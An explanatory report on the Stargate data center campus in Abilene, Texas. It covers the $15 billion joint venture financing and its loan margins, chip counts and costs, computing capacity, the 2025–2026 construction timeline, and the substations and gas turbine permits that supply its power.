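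payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. For $9.4 billion of debt, with r = 0.065 and n = 15, the annual payment is almost exactly $1.0 billion. The rent is 1.2 times the payment, which leaves $200 million a year for the owners. Lenders call that multiple the debt service coverage ratio and usually set a minimum for it.

This margin is sensitive to fairly small changes.

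| Case | Yearly rent | Yearly loan payment | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1,200 million | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| Rent 10% lower | $1,080 million | $1,000 million | $80 million |
| Rent 20% lower | $960 million | $1,000 million | $40 million short |
| Interest rate of 7.5% | $1,200 million | $1,065 million | $135 million |
| One year late, then 15 years of rent | $1,200 million | $1,065 million | $135 million |
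| One year late, then 14 years of rent | $1,200 million | $1,110 million | $90 million |

A rent cut of about 17 percent or an interest rate of about 9.5 percent would use up the margin. The delay cases assume that all eight buildings open a year late, after the joint venture has drawn the full loan. The venture would then owe about $610 million in interest for a year in which it collected no rent. The table adds that sum to the loan. If the banks insisted on cash instead, the owners would have to pay an amount equal to about three years of their expected margin. A real delay would probably affect only some buildings and cost less.

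The margin is also the owners' return. At $200 million a year, they would earn 3.6 percent on the $5.6 billion they invested, less than the assumed interest rate on the loan. After 15 years they would have received $3 billion, less than they put in. They would own the buildings free of debt, but the buildings would be old and would have no tenant unless Oracle stayed. Few investors would accept such a return, so the real terms must be better for the owners.

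One likely improvement is rent that rises every year, as it does in Realty Income's leases. With increases of 2.5 percent, the owners would receive about $6.5 billion over the 15 years instead of $3 billion. The starting rent could also be higher than 8 percent.

The owners may be counting mainly on a sale. A finished building with a reliable tenant is worth more than an unfinished one, because a buyer will accept a lower yearly return. If a buyer accepted yearly rent equal to 6 percent of the purchase price, $1.2 billion of rent would make the campus worth $20 billion. The owners could sell it, repay the $9.4 billion and keep $10.6 billion, nearly twice their investment. Sacra reports a projection that Crusoe's data centers will return 3.7 times the money invested over ten years. It does not say whether the projection refers to Abilene or how it was calculated, but the margin between rent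 and loan payments could hardly produce such a return without a large gain in the property's value.

A sale or a new loan will probably come well before the lease ends. According to Lev, data center construction loans usually last 12 to 36 months, and even a five-year loan would fall due by 2030. The 15-year payments in the example are therefore for the loan that replaces JPMorgan's. Its interest rate will depend on market conditions and lenders' view of Oracle at that time.

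### Who would lose, and in what order

If phase two costs 10 percent (about $1.16 billion) more than planned, any contractors who agreed to fixed prices would bear some of the excess. Crusoe would bear the next part if it promised the joint venture a maximum cost. The owners would have to put in the rest or persuade the banks to lend it.

According to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times, the loan has no recourse to Blue Owl or Crusoe. Read literally, this means the banks cannot make either company pay to finish the buildings. But the loan may still include a promise to complete the project, which is common in project finance and which a short news report could easily leave out. Even without such a promise, the owners would have a strong reason to pay, since they could lose everything they had invested if they abandoned the project. The banks would then hold unfinished buildings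 that earned no rent.

If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would take the first loss. It would still owe rent to the joint venture and would own a very large number of chips without a customer for them. It could offer the computing power to other companies, perhaps at a lower price. The owners and their banks would lose nothing as long as Oracle kept paying. A senior OpenAI executive, speaking to the Financial Times, described the approach as a question: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

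The protection is weaker than it looks because Oracle's finances depend increasingly on OpenAI. By November 2025 Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds to pay for its commitments to OpenAI, and analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets expected it to borrow $100 billion over four years to fulfill its OpenAI contracts. Oracle could probably absorb the cost of a dispute over one site, but if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would have unused capacity at several sites while still owing rent and interest on all of them.

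If Oracle itself stopped paying rent, the owners would lose their income first. The joint venture could use any cash reserves to keep up the loan payments for a while before defaulting. The Financial Times reported that JPMorgan would then take ownership of the land and the data center. But Lancium owns the land, so the lenders would more likely take over the buildings and the ground lease, and would have to go on paying Lancium to keep them.

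The lenders could look for a new tenant or sell the campus. With $9.4 billion outstanding, they would recover everything if it sold for at least 63 percent of its cost, ignoring unpaid interest and legal expenses. The owners would bear the first $5.6 billion of losses, much of which would fall on investors in Blue Owl's funds. If the campus sold for less than 63 percent of its cost, the banks would also lose money, normally in proportion to their shares of the loan. Their position would improve as the loan was repaid. In the assumed example, the debt would fall to about $7.2 billion after five years.

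A 37 percent cushion is substantial for an ordinary property, but it may protect these lenders less. Oracle would be most likely to default when demand for AI computing had fallen, and other data centers would probably be looking for tenants then too. The chips would not help the lenders much either, because they belong to Oracle and are not part of the buildings.

### The terms that remain private

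The most obvious missing detail is the interest rate, which the joint venture has not published. Construction loans often carry a floating rate, which moves with the market, and borrowers can pay a bank to fix or limit it. The joint venture has not disclosed any such protection. It has not published the loan's due date either, so outsiders cannot tell how long the owners have to refinance it.

Guarantees could change the order in which the parties take losses. Crusoe may have promised to complete the buildings, and if an Oracle subsidiary signed the lease, its parent company may have guaranteed the rent. Without that guarantee, the subsidiary's lease would be worth much less to the banks than Oracle's credit rating suggests. Oracle may also have the right to pay less rent or end the lease if the buildings open late or lose power too often.

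The partners have not disclosed their ownership shares. Primary's contribution was small, and Crusoe's cash contribution must also have been limited, because it had raised $600 million in its latest funding round and the project needed about $5.6 billion beyond the loans. Blue Owl's funds therefore probably supplied most of the $5.6 billion. The partners may divide the profit in different proportions, since developers often receive a larger share than they paid for in return for finding the site and the tenant and managing construction.

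The partners may not all have invested on the same terms. In the May announcement, Bill Stein of Primary grouped Blue Owl among "financial lenders," although its funds are owners. He may have chosen his words loosely, but investors in such projects sometimes receive preferred equity, which entitles them to a fixed return before the other owners get anything. If Blue Owl's funds hold preferred equity, Crusoe would lose its investment before they lost theirs.

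The partners also have not explained how any of them can leave. An agreement of this kind usually sets out who may sell a share, whether the others can buy it first, and who can force a sale of the whole property. Those rights matter a good deal if the owners expect to make most of their profit from selling or refinancing the Abilene campus. Crusoe might want its money back quickly to build elsewhere, while Blue Owl's funds might prefer to keep collecting Oracle's rent.

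## What the $15 billion pays for and what it leaves out

The joint venture owns the buildings and the equipment that powers and cools them, but none of the computers inside. In their May 2025 announcement, Crusoe and its partners described the $15 billion as funding for the data center's construction and mentioned chips only as something the buildings would hold. Marc Lipschultz, Blue Owl's co-chief executive, was less exact on an investor call that October, when he said his firm had anchored the financing of "approximately $15 billion of project value," according to the transcript, Blue Owl Capital's *3Q 2025 Earnings* (2025). Project value can include interest, fees and the developer's profit, so the contractors' bills may total less than $15 billion.

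Oracle supplies the computers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the Abilene supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. On 23 May 2025, the Financial Times, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for the site. Oracle and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the report, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*. If the report is right, the chips cost more than two and a half times as much as the buildings.

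### How many chips each building holds

The May announcement gives each building a capacity of up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s," and Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* repeats the number. It cannot be right as written, because an NVL72 is a whole rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, that holds 72 GPUs. Each rack contains 36 GB200s, and each GB200 combines two GPUs with a central processor.

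Power consumption shows which unit Crusoe meant. Van Nieuwerburgh uses a figure of about 142 kilowatts for a rack of the slightly newer GB300 model, rounded to 140 in the table.

| Meaning of "50,000" | GPUs per building | Racks per building | Power for the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 50,000 | 694 | 97 megawatts |
| GB200 units | 100,000 | 1,389 | 194 megawatts |
| NVL72 racks | 3.6 million | 50,000 | 7,000 megawatts |

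Each building has 103 megawatts of IT power, so only the first row fits, leaving about six megawatts for storage and for network equipment outside the racks. Fifty thousand full racks would need nearly six times the electricity the entire campus can draw.

Epoch AI has seen this mistake elsewhere and notes that industry sources who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secured $11.6 billion for a massive data center* gives a capacity of up to 50,000 Blackwell chips per building. That matches Crusoe's October 2024 figure of 100,000 GPUs for the first two buildings combined.

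All eight buildings would therefore hold about 400,000 GPUs. Bloomberg had earlier reported, according to Data Center Dynamics, that OpenAI and Oracle would install 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026. Even if each GB200 contained two GPUs, they would fill less than a third of the campus, so Bloomberg's sources were probably describing an early order.

### The price of the chips

The 400,000 chips reported by the Financial Times would match the campus's capacity if the newspaper meant GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) counts them as GB200 units with two GPUs each, which would make 800,000 GPUs. Those would fill about 11,100 racks and need roughly 1,560 megawatts, almost twice the campus's IT power, so they would not all fit in Abilene.

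The $40 billion price, however, fits 800,000 GPUs better than 400,000. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a complete GB300 rack at about $4 million, and the price works out to $3.6 million per rack for 800,000 GPUs but $7.2 million for 400,000.

No public source resolves this discrepancy. Oracle may have ordered some of the chips for other sites, or the $40 billion may include networking, storage and support. The newspaper's sources may also have combined a dollar figure for one order with a chip count for another. The power limit is better established than the price, so 400,000 GPUs is a fairly safe estimate for the campus. The $40 billion is probably the most that Oracle would have spent to equip it once.

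### Why the campus has both 824 megawatts and 1.2 gigawatts

Oracle has indirectly confirmed Epoch AI's figure of 824 megawatts of IT power for the campus. According to Epoch AI, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026 that six of the buildings represented 618 megawatts, or 75 percent of total capacity, which implies a total of 824 megawatts.

The announced 1.2 gigawatts includes power for cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI estimates at about 350 megawatts. That much power would be enough to run the computers in three more buildings.

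That overhead looks high compared with Crusoe's impact report, which says the company designs data centers for a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 to 1.3 on average. A ratio in that range would put the campus at 990 to 1,070 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about 1.43. But the ratio is usually averaged over a period, often a year, while Epoch AI calculates it at full capacity, when the cooling has to handle the hottest days. The campus cools its water with air in large outdoor chillers, which saves water in a dry region but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in a Texas summer. Both figures could be accurate if the campus draws close to 1.2 gigawatts on only a few afternoons a year.

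### Two estimates of the full cost

Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 paper gives costs for a typical 200-megawatt AI campus: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the computers. Six such campuses would total 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Abilene campus directly, at $31.2 billion. The table's breakdown of that total comes from multiplying Epoch's more detailed figures for the first two buildings by four.

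| | Buildings and power | Computers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, scaled to 1.2 gigawatts | $15.6 billion | $33.6 billion | $49.2 billion |
| Epoch AI | $9.7 billion | $21.5 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Reported for Abilene | $15.0 billion | about $40 billion | about $55 billion |

The two estimates are $18 billion apart, and three differences in their assumptions each account for about a third of the gap.

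Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that a campus needs only 1.2 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers. A 1.2-gigawatt campus would then have 1,000 megawatts for its computers, 176 more than the Abilene campus has. At his prices, the computers to use those extra megawatts would cost about $5.9 billion.

He also assumes a higher price per megawatt of computers, $33.6 million compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about $26 million. Over 824 megawatts, the difference adds $6.2 billion. His price is for a campus full of new GB300 racks. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every data center in its database, regardless of chip type or installation date, because it has found that the cost of AI chips per watt barely changes over time. It warns that real costs depend heavily on the hardware and the negotiated price.

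The remaining $5.9 billion comes from the buildings and their power supply. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes $13 million per megawatt of total facility power, while Epoch AI's estimate works out to a little over $8 million.

Epoch AI also lowered its rate, from $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) to $38 billion a year later. At the older rate, its estimate for the same campus would have been about $36 billion. The $5 billion difference comes entirely from the model, so the $31.2 billion is a rough guide to Abilene's cost, not a record of what anyone spent.

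The $15 billion that the joint venture raised is a better figure for the buildings than either estimate. It is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $15.6 billion, but this is partly a coincidence, because his total includes $2.4 billion for substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection, most of which Lancium supplies in Abilene. Without them, his figure is $13.2 billion, nearly $2 billion less than the joint venture raised.

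Some of that probably went toward a gas power plant, since Kirkland & Ellis lists on-site generation among the features of phase one. Interest during construction would account for another part, perhaps $250 million on phase two at the rate assumed earlier. Building so quickly also raises costs, because contractors have to pay overtime and employ thousands of workers at once.

The joint venture's money covers about a quarter of the investment in the campus if Oracle spent $40 billion on chips for it. The share rises to about two fifths if the computers cost $21.5 billion, Epoch AI's figure, which would bring the total investment to about $36.5 billion.

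### What the computers can do

GPUs differ so much in speed that counting them says little about a data center's computing power. Epoch AI instead converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's earlier H100 chips that would have the same peak speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of each chip ÷ peak speed of an H100

The speed is the number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers commonly use to train large models. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion per second and a Blackwell GPU about 5 quadrillion, so one Blackwell GPU is as fast as roughly 2.5 H100s.

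Epoch AI's data for May 2026 list 100,800 GPUs in two of the newer Abilene buildings. Each building's 50,400 GPUs fill exactly 700 racks and equal about 127,000 H100-equivalents. The total for all eight buildings is 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the later buildings contain B300 chips, a newer version of the B200, because the outdoor chillers are slightly larger and the timing fits. Oracle has not disclosed the chip type, but Epoch AI gives both chips the same speed in the number format used here, so the total would not change.

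The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. One building in Abilene has more than that. By late 2025 Nvidia and other chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the finished campus would have equaled about 7 percent of that total.

The amount of computation in a training run is the peak speed of the chips, multiplied by the share of that speed they achieve in practice and by the length of the run. The campus has a peak speed of about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. A data center with 100,000 H100s would need two and a half years to do the same work, and the model would be out of date by then. The campus estimate assumes that all eight buildings can work on one model, which requires very fast connections between them.

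OpenAI used the campus before it was complete. It trained GPT-5.5 there on GB200 systems, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. It released the model on 23 April 2026, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). At the time, only two buildings were running, with about 255,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the eventual total. OpenAI may have done part of the training elsewhere, since developers train models in several stages and can use a different site for each.

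The same chips can also run finished models for users. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 10 percent of their peak speed. The share is low because the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. The campus could then produce about a billion tokens per second, which would give each of a billion people about 86,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a novel. A larger model, or one that reasons at length before answering, would use up this capacity much faster.

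The campus will not stay exceptional for long. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, two and a half times what Abilene has. It expected Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater data centers to reach 5 million each when complete.

### Fifteen-year buildings and five-year chips

Chips lose their value much faster than buildings. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares costs over only three years, on the grounds that data center GPUs often last no longer than that. Three years is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates that a typical data center with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $13 billion a year to own and run if the chips last three years, and about $7 billion if they last seven.

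An old chip may still work when its owner replaces it. The campus has a limited supply of electricity, and a newer chip usually does more computing per megawatt, so at some point Oracle would earn more by giving the space and power to new chips than by keeping the old ones running. Over a 15-year lease, it could fill the buildings with chips between two and five times.

A 15-year lease therefore suits the buildings, which should still be useful after several generations of chips, so lenders can safely spread repayments over the whole lease. A loan against chips on the same terms would be far riskier. With equal yearly payments at 6.5 percent interest, the borrower would still owe 76 percent of the loan after five years, when the chips might be worth very little. Banks have long lent against aircraft, which also earn rent, and some investors now want to treat GPUs the same way. Van Nieuwerburgh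 considers the comparison imperfect because AI hardware has a shorter economic life and new technology can make it obsolete.

The buildings can also become outdated. Older data centers used racks of 5 to 10 kilowatts and cooled them with air, and many cannot hold today's racks without major alterations. If racks in the 2030s need several times the 140 kilowatts of an NVL72, Abilene will need much of its wiring and cooling replaced. The grid connection and substations would keep their value better, because any kind of computer needs electricity. During the lease, most of this risk falls on Oracle, which owes rent whether or not the buildings suit its latest chips, unless the contract allows it to leave early.

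The difference in lifespan also makes the buildings a smaller share of the yearly cost than of the original investment. To convert a purchase price into a yearly cost, including a return on the money invested, Epoch AI multiplies it by 0.13 for buildings and 0.24 for servers and networking. At those rates, $15 billion of buildings costs $1.95 billion a year. The computers cost $5.2 billion a year if Oracle paid Epoch AI's estimated price, and $9.6 billion if it paid the reported $40 billion.

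The $15 billion does not cover electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes or water. Epoch AI estimates that these cost about $186 million a year for the first two buildings, which suggests around $740 million for all eight. The buildings would then account for between a sixth and a quarter of the total yearly cost.

These proportions help explain why Oracle and OpenAI cared so much about speed. If all the chips sat idle for a month because the buildings lacked power, Oracle would lose between $430 million and $800 million of their useful life. The buildings cost only about $160 million a month. A tenant in that position can reasonably pay a developer extra to finish early, even if that raises the construction budget.

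### Lancium's $600 million

The $15 billion also leaves out Lancium's land and electrical equipment, for which Lancium borrows separately. *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development* (Wilson, 2025) reported the $600 million debt package on 16 October 2025, five months after the joint venture was announced. The Spanish bank Santander was the sole underwriter, meaning it committed to lend before bringing in any other lenders.

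Lancium may use the loan for other projects as well as the Abilene campus. Mintz's *Sustainable Energy Infrastructure Client Feature* (2026) likewise describes Abilene as only the beginning of the program. Mintz, a law firm, advised Wilmington Trust, the deal's collateral agent, which holds the claim on the borrower's assets for the lenders. Those assets have not been listed publicly, but they presumably belong to Lancium, since the joint venture had already pledged its buildings to JPMorgan and the other banks.

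How much of the loan Lancium has spent in Abilene is not public, but even all of it would add only 4 percent to the $15 billion. The loan is a quarter of the $2.4 billion that power infrastructure for a 1.2-gigawatt campus would cost by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. It was not meant to cover all of the power infrastructure, since Lancium had paid for its first substation years earlier and the joint venture probably paid for the gas plant.

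## Building and powering the eight buildings, June 2025 to November 2026

Crusoe finished its first building quickly and then fell behind on the others. It expected to energize the two phase one buildings in the first half of 2025, according to insideHPC. In March 2025, it announced that it would complete the six phase two buildings in mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that building 1 came into full use in late September 2025 and the last two buildings at the start of November 2026.

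### Promised and actual dates

| Building | Target | In full use, by Epoch AI's estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half of 2025 | About 26 September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| 2 | First half of 2025 | About 24 December 2025 | State building filing, satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 in building permits, mid-2026 in the announcement | About 23 May 2026 | Oracle's post of 22 April, satellite images |
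| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | About 1 November 2026 | Extrapolation from building 3 |

On 30 September 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was live and that it had energized both buildings within a year of starting work in June 2024. By this account, phase one met its target if "energized" means only that the buildings had electricity. A tenant may take months more to fill a building with computers. Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and by the time of the announcement the campus was running early training work and some finished models.

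The second building was not yet in full use. Reporters who toured the site that month found one building operating and the second nearly complete, according to *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*, a news story republished by Value The Markets. State filings collected by Glenn K. Lockwood show that the builders did not plan to finish the second building's interior until December.

Phase two gradually fell behind schedule. Crusoe put up the last piece of the eighth building's frame in November 2025, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) still gave mid-2026 as the completion date for the whole campus. By March 2026 the date had moved to the end of the year, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe Plans 900 MW Campus in Abilene to Support Microsoft Workloads*.

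If mid-2026 means the end of June, then by Epoch AI's dates buildings 3 and 4 are on time, the next two are more than two months late and the last two are four months late, an average delay of about two months. At the 6.5 percent interest assumed earlier, two more months on a fully drawn $7.1 billion loan would cost the joint venture about $77 million, which is small compared with the $4.5 billion of other funding in phase two. The actual cost may be lower, because rent often starts when the tenant takes over a building, before its chips are running.

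### How outsiders follow the construction

Crusoe and Oracle rarely give dates for individual buildings, so most of the table comes from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates how much power a building can support by measuring its chillers, which stand outdoors and show up in satellite images. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building can run only as many chips as its chillers can cool. Epoch AI then checks the estimate against permits and company statements. For Abilene, it had blueprints from an air permit application and a description of the substations by Mortenson, a contractor.

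Chillers can be installed long before the chips, so Epoch AI uses the vehicles parked outside a building to judge whether it is in use. In its image of 26 September 2025, many cars were parked in neat rows beside building 1, while trucks and construction equipment surrounded building 2. By 15 January 2026, building 2 looked as finished as building 1. It could have come into use at any time between the two images. Epoch AI chose 24 December because a state filing listed that as the completion date for four data halls and an office. The dates in such filings are the builder's plans, so they can be too early.

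Buildings 3 and 4 are the best example of how uncertain these dates are. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that an estimated four of the eight buildings were operational. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from outside on 24 March, and building 4 was due by then according to a filing. Five days later, on 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational in Abilene, which is the IT power of only two buildings. In its current timeline, Epoch AI moves the opening of buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May, allowing a month after Oracle's post. It also notes that fewer cars were parked beside them in March than beside the first two buildings.

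Even 23 May may be slightly early. On 9 June Crusoe (2026) still described two buildings as operational and six as under construction. Companies sometimes reuse old descriptions in press releases, but Oracle's chip deliveries also suggest a later date. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors on 10 September that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter from June to August. He said this was 1.9 times the previous quarter's number, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That makes the earlier figure about 69,000 and the total about 200,000, almost exactly what four buildings hold, so the chips were very probably for buildings 3 to 6. By the end of May Oracle had delivered enough to fill building 3 and about two fifths of building 4. At the June-to-August pace, building 4 would have been full around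 the third week of June.

Magouyrk also said on the call that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, but he gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimated when those two would be running by comparing building 8 with building 3. In March 2026 building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had looked in September 2025. Epoch AI had building 3 running seven months later, in April, so it expected building 8 to be running in October. It has since changed building 3's date to 23 May, and the same method now gives about 18 November for building 8.

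A calculation from Oracle's delivery rate gives a similar date. Filling two more buildings takes about 100,000 GPUs, which Oracle would need a little over two months to deliver at its summer pace. If it started on 1 September and the buildings were ready, it would finish in the second week of November. Buildings 7 and 8 were therefore probably running by the end of November, though neither calculation is based on a statement from Oracle, Crusoe or OpenAI.

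In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the campus would pass one gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026. The campus needed seven buildings to reach that level, and did so about four months later than forecast, roughly two years and five months after land clearing began. For the large data centers Epoch AI was tracking, some of them still unfinished, the time to reach one gigawatt ranged from one to 3.6 years.

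### The substations and the Texas grid

The campus gets electricity from the Texas grid, which ERCOT manages, and from the gas plant on the site. Grid power comes through Lancium's two substations. Cables then carry it to the buildings, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again for the racks.

The 200-megawatt substation was ready before construction of the data center began. The one-gigawatt substation took much longer. In May 2025, the developers' promotional material described contracts for 1.2 gigawatts of power by the end of that year, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. Epoch AI found the larger substation incomplete in September 2025 and nearly complete in mid-January 2026. It looked complete in late July.

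The next table compares the buildings' peak power demand, which Epoch AI estimates at 147 megawatts each, with the power available to them. The available power includes the small substation's nominal 200 megawatts and the 360 megawatts the gas plant can produce with every turbine running.

| Buildings running | Peak demand | Small substation only | Small substation and gas plant | Both substations, no gas |
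|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 294 MW | 94 MW short | 266 MW spare | 906 MW spare |
| 4 | 588 MW | 388 MW short | 28 MW short | 612 MW spare |
| 6 | 882 MW | 682 MW short | 322 MW short | 318 MW spare |
| 8 | 1,176 MW | 976 MW short | 616 MW short | 24 MW spare |

Lancium enlarged the small substation in 2024, and Epoch AI considers it sufficient for the first two buildings, so the 94-megawatt shortfall in the first row is probably not real. The other shortfalls would usually be smaller than shown, because the chips rarely all draw full power on the hottest afternoon of the year. Even so, the gas plant and the small substation could support only about four buildings. The computers in six buildings need 618 megawatts, excluding cooling, so if Oracle's customer was using everything it had received by September 2026, the large substation was almost certainly supplying power by then.

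With both substations working, the grid connection almost exactly matches the campus's peak demand. That leaves little for the two Microsoft buildings next door, which are to have their own power plant, according to Crusoe (2026). ERCOT may also have less power to deliver than the substations are rated to carry, particularly in extreme weather.

### The gas plant

Developers build their own power plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, the largest data center market, that wait grew from two years to as much as seven, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Cleanview also reports that the most efficient gas turbines, which are used in combined-cycle plants, had waiting lists of up to seven years. These plants use the gas turbine's hot exhaust to make steam that drives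 a second turbine.

Crusoe bought simple-cycle turbines, which burn more gas for the same electricity than turbines whose exhaust heat is recovered. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's pollution regulator, lists ten of them in a draft of the site's *Federal Operating Permit*. Five are GE LM2500s, which are derived from an aircraft engine and have a capacity of 34.1 megawatts each. The other five are Titan 350s from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company, and must produce about 38 megawatts each to reach the plant's total of 360.5 megawatts.

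According to satellite images analyzed in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, the power plant took 13 months to build, from December 2024 to January 2026. Only five turbines were in place when Crusoe announced that phase one was live.

Crusoe got the plant approved quickly by using minor permits. A new source of heavy pollution normally needs a major permit, which involves an environmental review and a public comment period. Texas lets smaller sources avoid both by registering under standard rules written in advance. Crusoe registered the turbines under a standard permit for power generation and the campus's 62 emergency diesel generators under a "permit by rule," which Floodlight says regulators commonly use for dry cleaners and gas stations.

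The sources give different dates for the turbine permits. TCEQ lists 22 January 2025, the day after the Stargate announcement at the White House. Floodlight dates the minor permits to 2024. Cleanview reports in its article on Stargate's delays that Crusoe applied five months before the announcement and received approval six days later, but its page on the campus dates the application to January 2025. TCEQ's date is the most reliable, unless it belongs to a later revision of an earlier approval.

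The permits let the turbines and generators together release over 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, plus 1,000 tons of other air pollutants, according to Floodlight. That limit is high enough for the turbines to run at full power all year, which would produce about 3.2 million megawatt-hours. Simple-cycle gas turbines emit roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the total would be about 1.6 million tons. If the plant ran only 5 percent of the time, it would emit about 80,000 tons.

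No federal limit on carbon dioxide applies to the plant. According to TCEQ's draft permit, the federal greenhouse gas standard for power plants does not cover the turbines, because the plant sells no electricity to a utility. The plant still needs the permit because of other pollutants. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), an environmental consultant's filing for the project, classifies the site as a major source of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds. A major source under the operating permit rules can still qualify for minor construction permits, because the threshold for a plant of this type is generally 100 tons of a pollutant per year under the operating permit rules and 250 tons under the construction permit rules.

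The same filing transferred the permits from Abilene DC 1, LLC to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association on 24 June 2025, a month after the phase two financing. Property owners often set up such associations to run shared facilities, so the gas plant probably serves the whole campus, not just the first buildings.

Crusoe later applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* for the application lists proposed yearly emissions of about 760 tons of nitrogen oxides, 870 tons of carbon monoxide and 313 tons of fine particles. TCEQ says only that the electricity is for data center buildings on the site, so it could go to the campus, to Microsoft or to both.

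Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that all of this belonged in one permit. He thinks applying in stages could violate the agency's rules against splitting up a project to keep each part small. Crusoe had announced in July 2024 that it planned to expand the campus to 1.2 gigawatts. It is harder to show that Crusoe already planned to burn much more gas, because its public plan at the time relied on renewable power. TCEQ told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation.

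### Backup or main supply

Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup power. But when Sam Altman showed reporters the site in September 2025, he said, "We're burning gas to run this data center," and added that he hoped Stargate would rely on many other sources in the long run. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that the campus was drawing on both gas and the grid. In late March a Floodlight journalist had used a thermal camera to film one of the ten turbines running, though operators also run backup turbines to test them.

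Cleanview suggests that the gas plant may have begun as a main source of power and would become a backup once the grid connection grew. Altman's remark and Epoch AI's report are consistent with that account. The first two buildings may not have needed the gas, since the small substation was probably enough for both. Buildings 3 and 4 did need it if they opened before the large substation was supplying power. By late summer 2026 the substations could in principle supply the whole campus. Crusoe has not published how much gas the turbines burn, so it is unknown whether it has since turned them off for most of the year.

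Another application suggests that the five GE turbines are meant as backup. Crusoe's side has asked the state to let each of them burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)*. Diesel would be useful if a winter storm cut both the gas supply and grid power, as happened in Texas in February 2021. The draft operating permit includes a 40,000-barrel diesel tank, enough to run the five turbines at full power for about six days.

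The 62 diesel generators can produce about 170 megawatts. Together with the gas plant, they could supply 530 megawatts of backup power, less than half of the campus's peak demand. If the grid failed completely, Oracle and OpenAI would have to shut down most of the computers. Chatbot users would notice the interruption at once, but the effect on training would be less serious because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and can resume from the last one.

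This differs considerably from the October 2024 plan, which relied on wind and perhaps a large solar installation on the site. Crusoe still emphasizes renewables, and Cleanview quotes it as saying that it draws "primarily" on the region's "robust and growing supply of renewable energy" through the grid. West Texas has a lot of wind power, and buying from the grid supports it. But the campus runs day and night, and on a calm night its grid electricity comes largely from gas, coal and nuclear plants. Neither Cleanview nor Epoch AI lists a solar installation among the campus's power sources in 2026.

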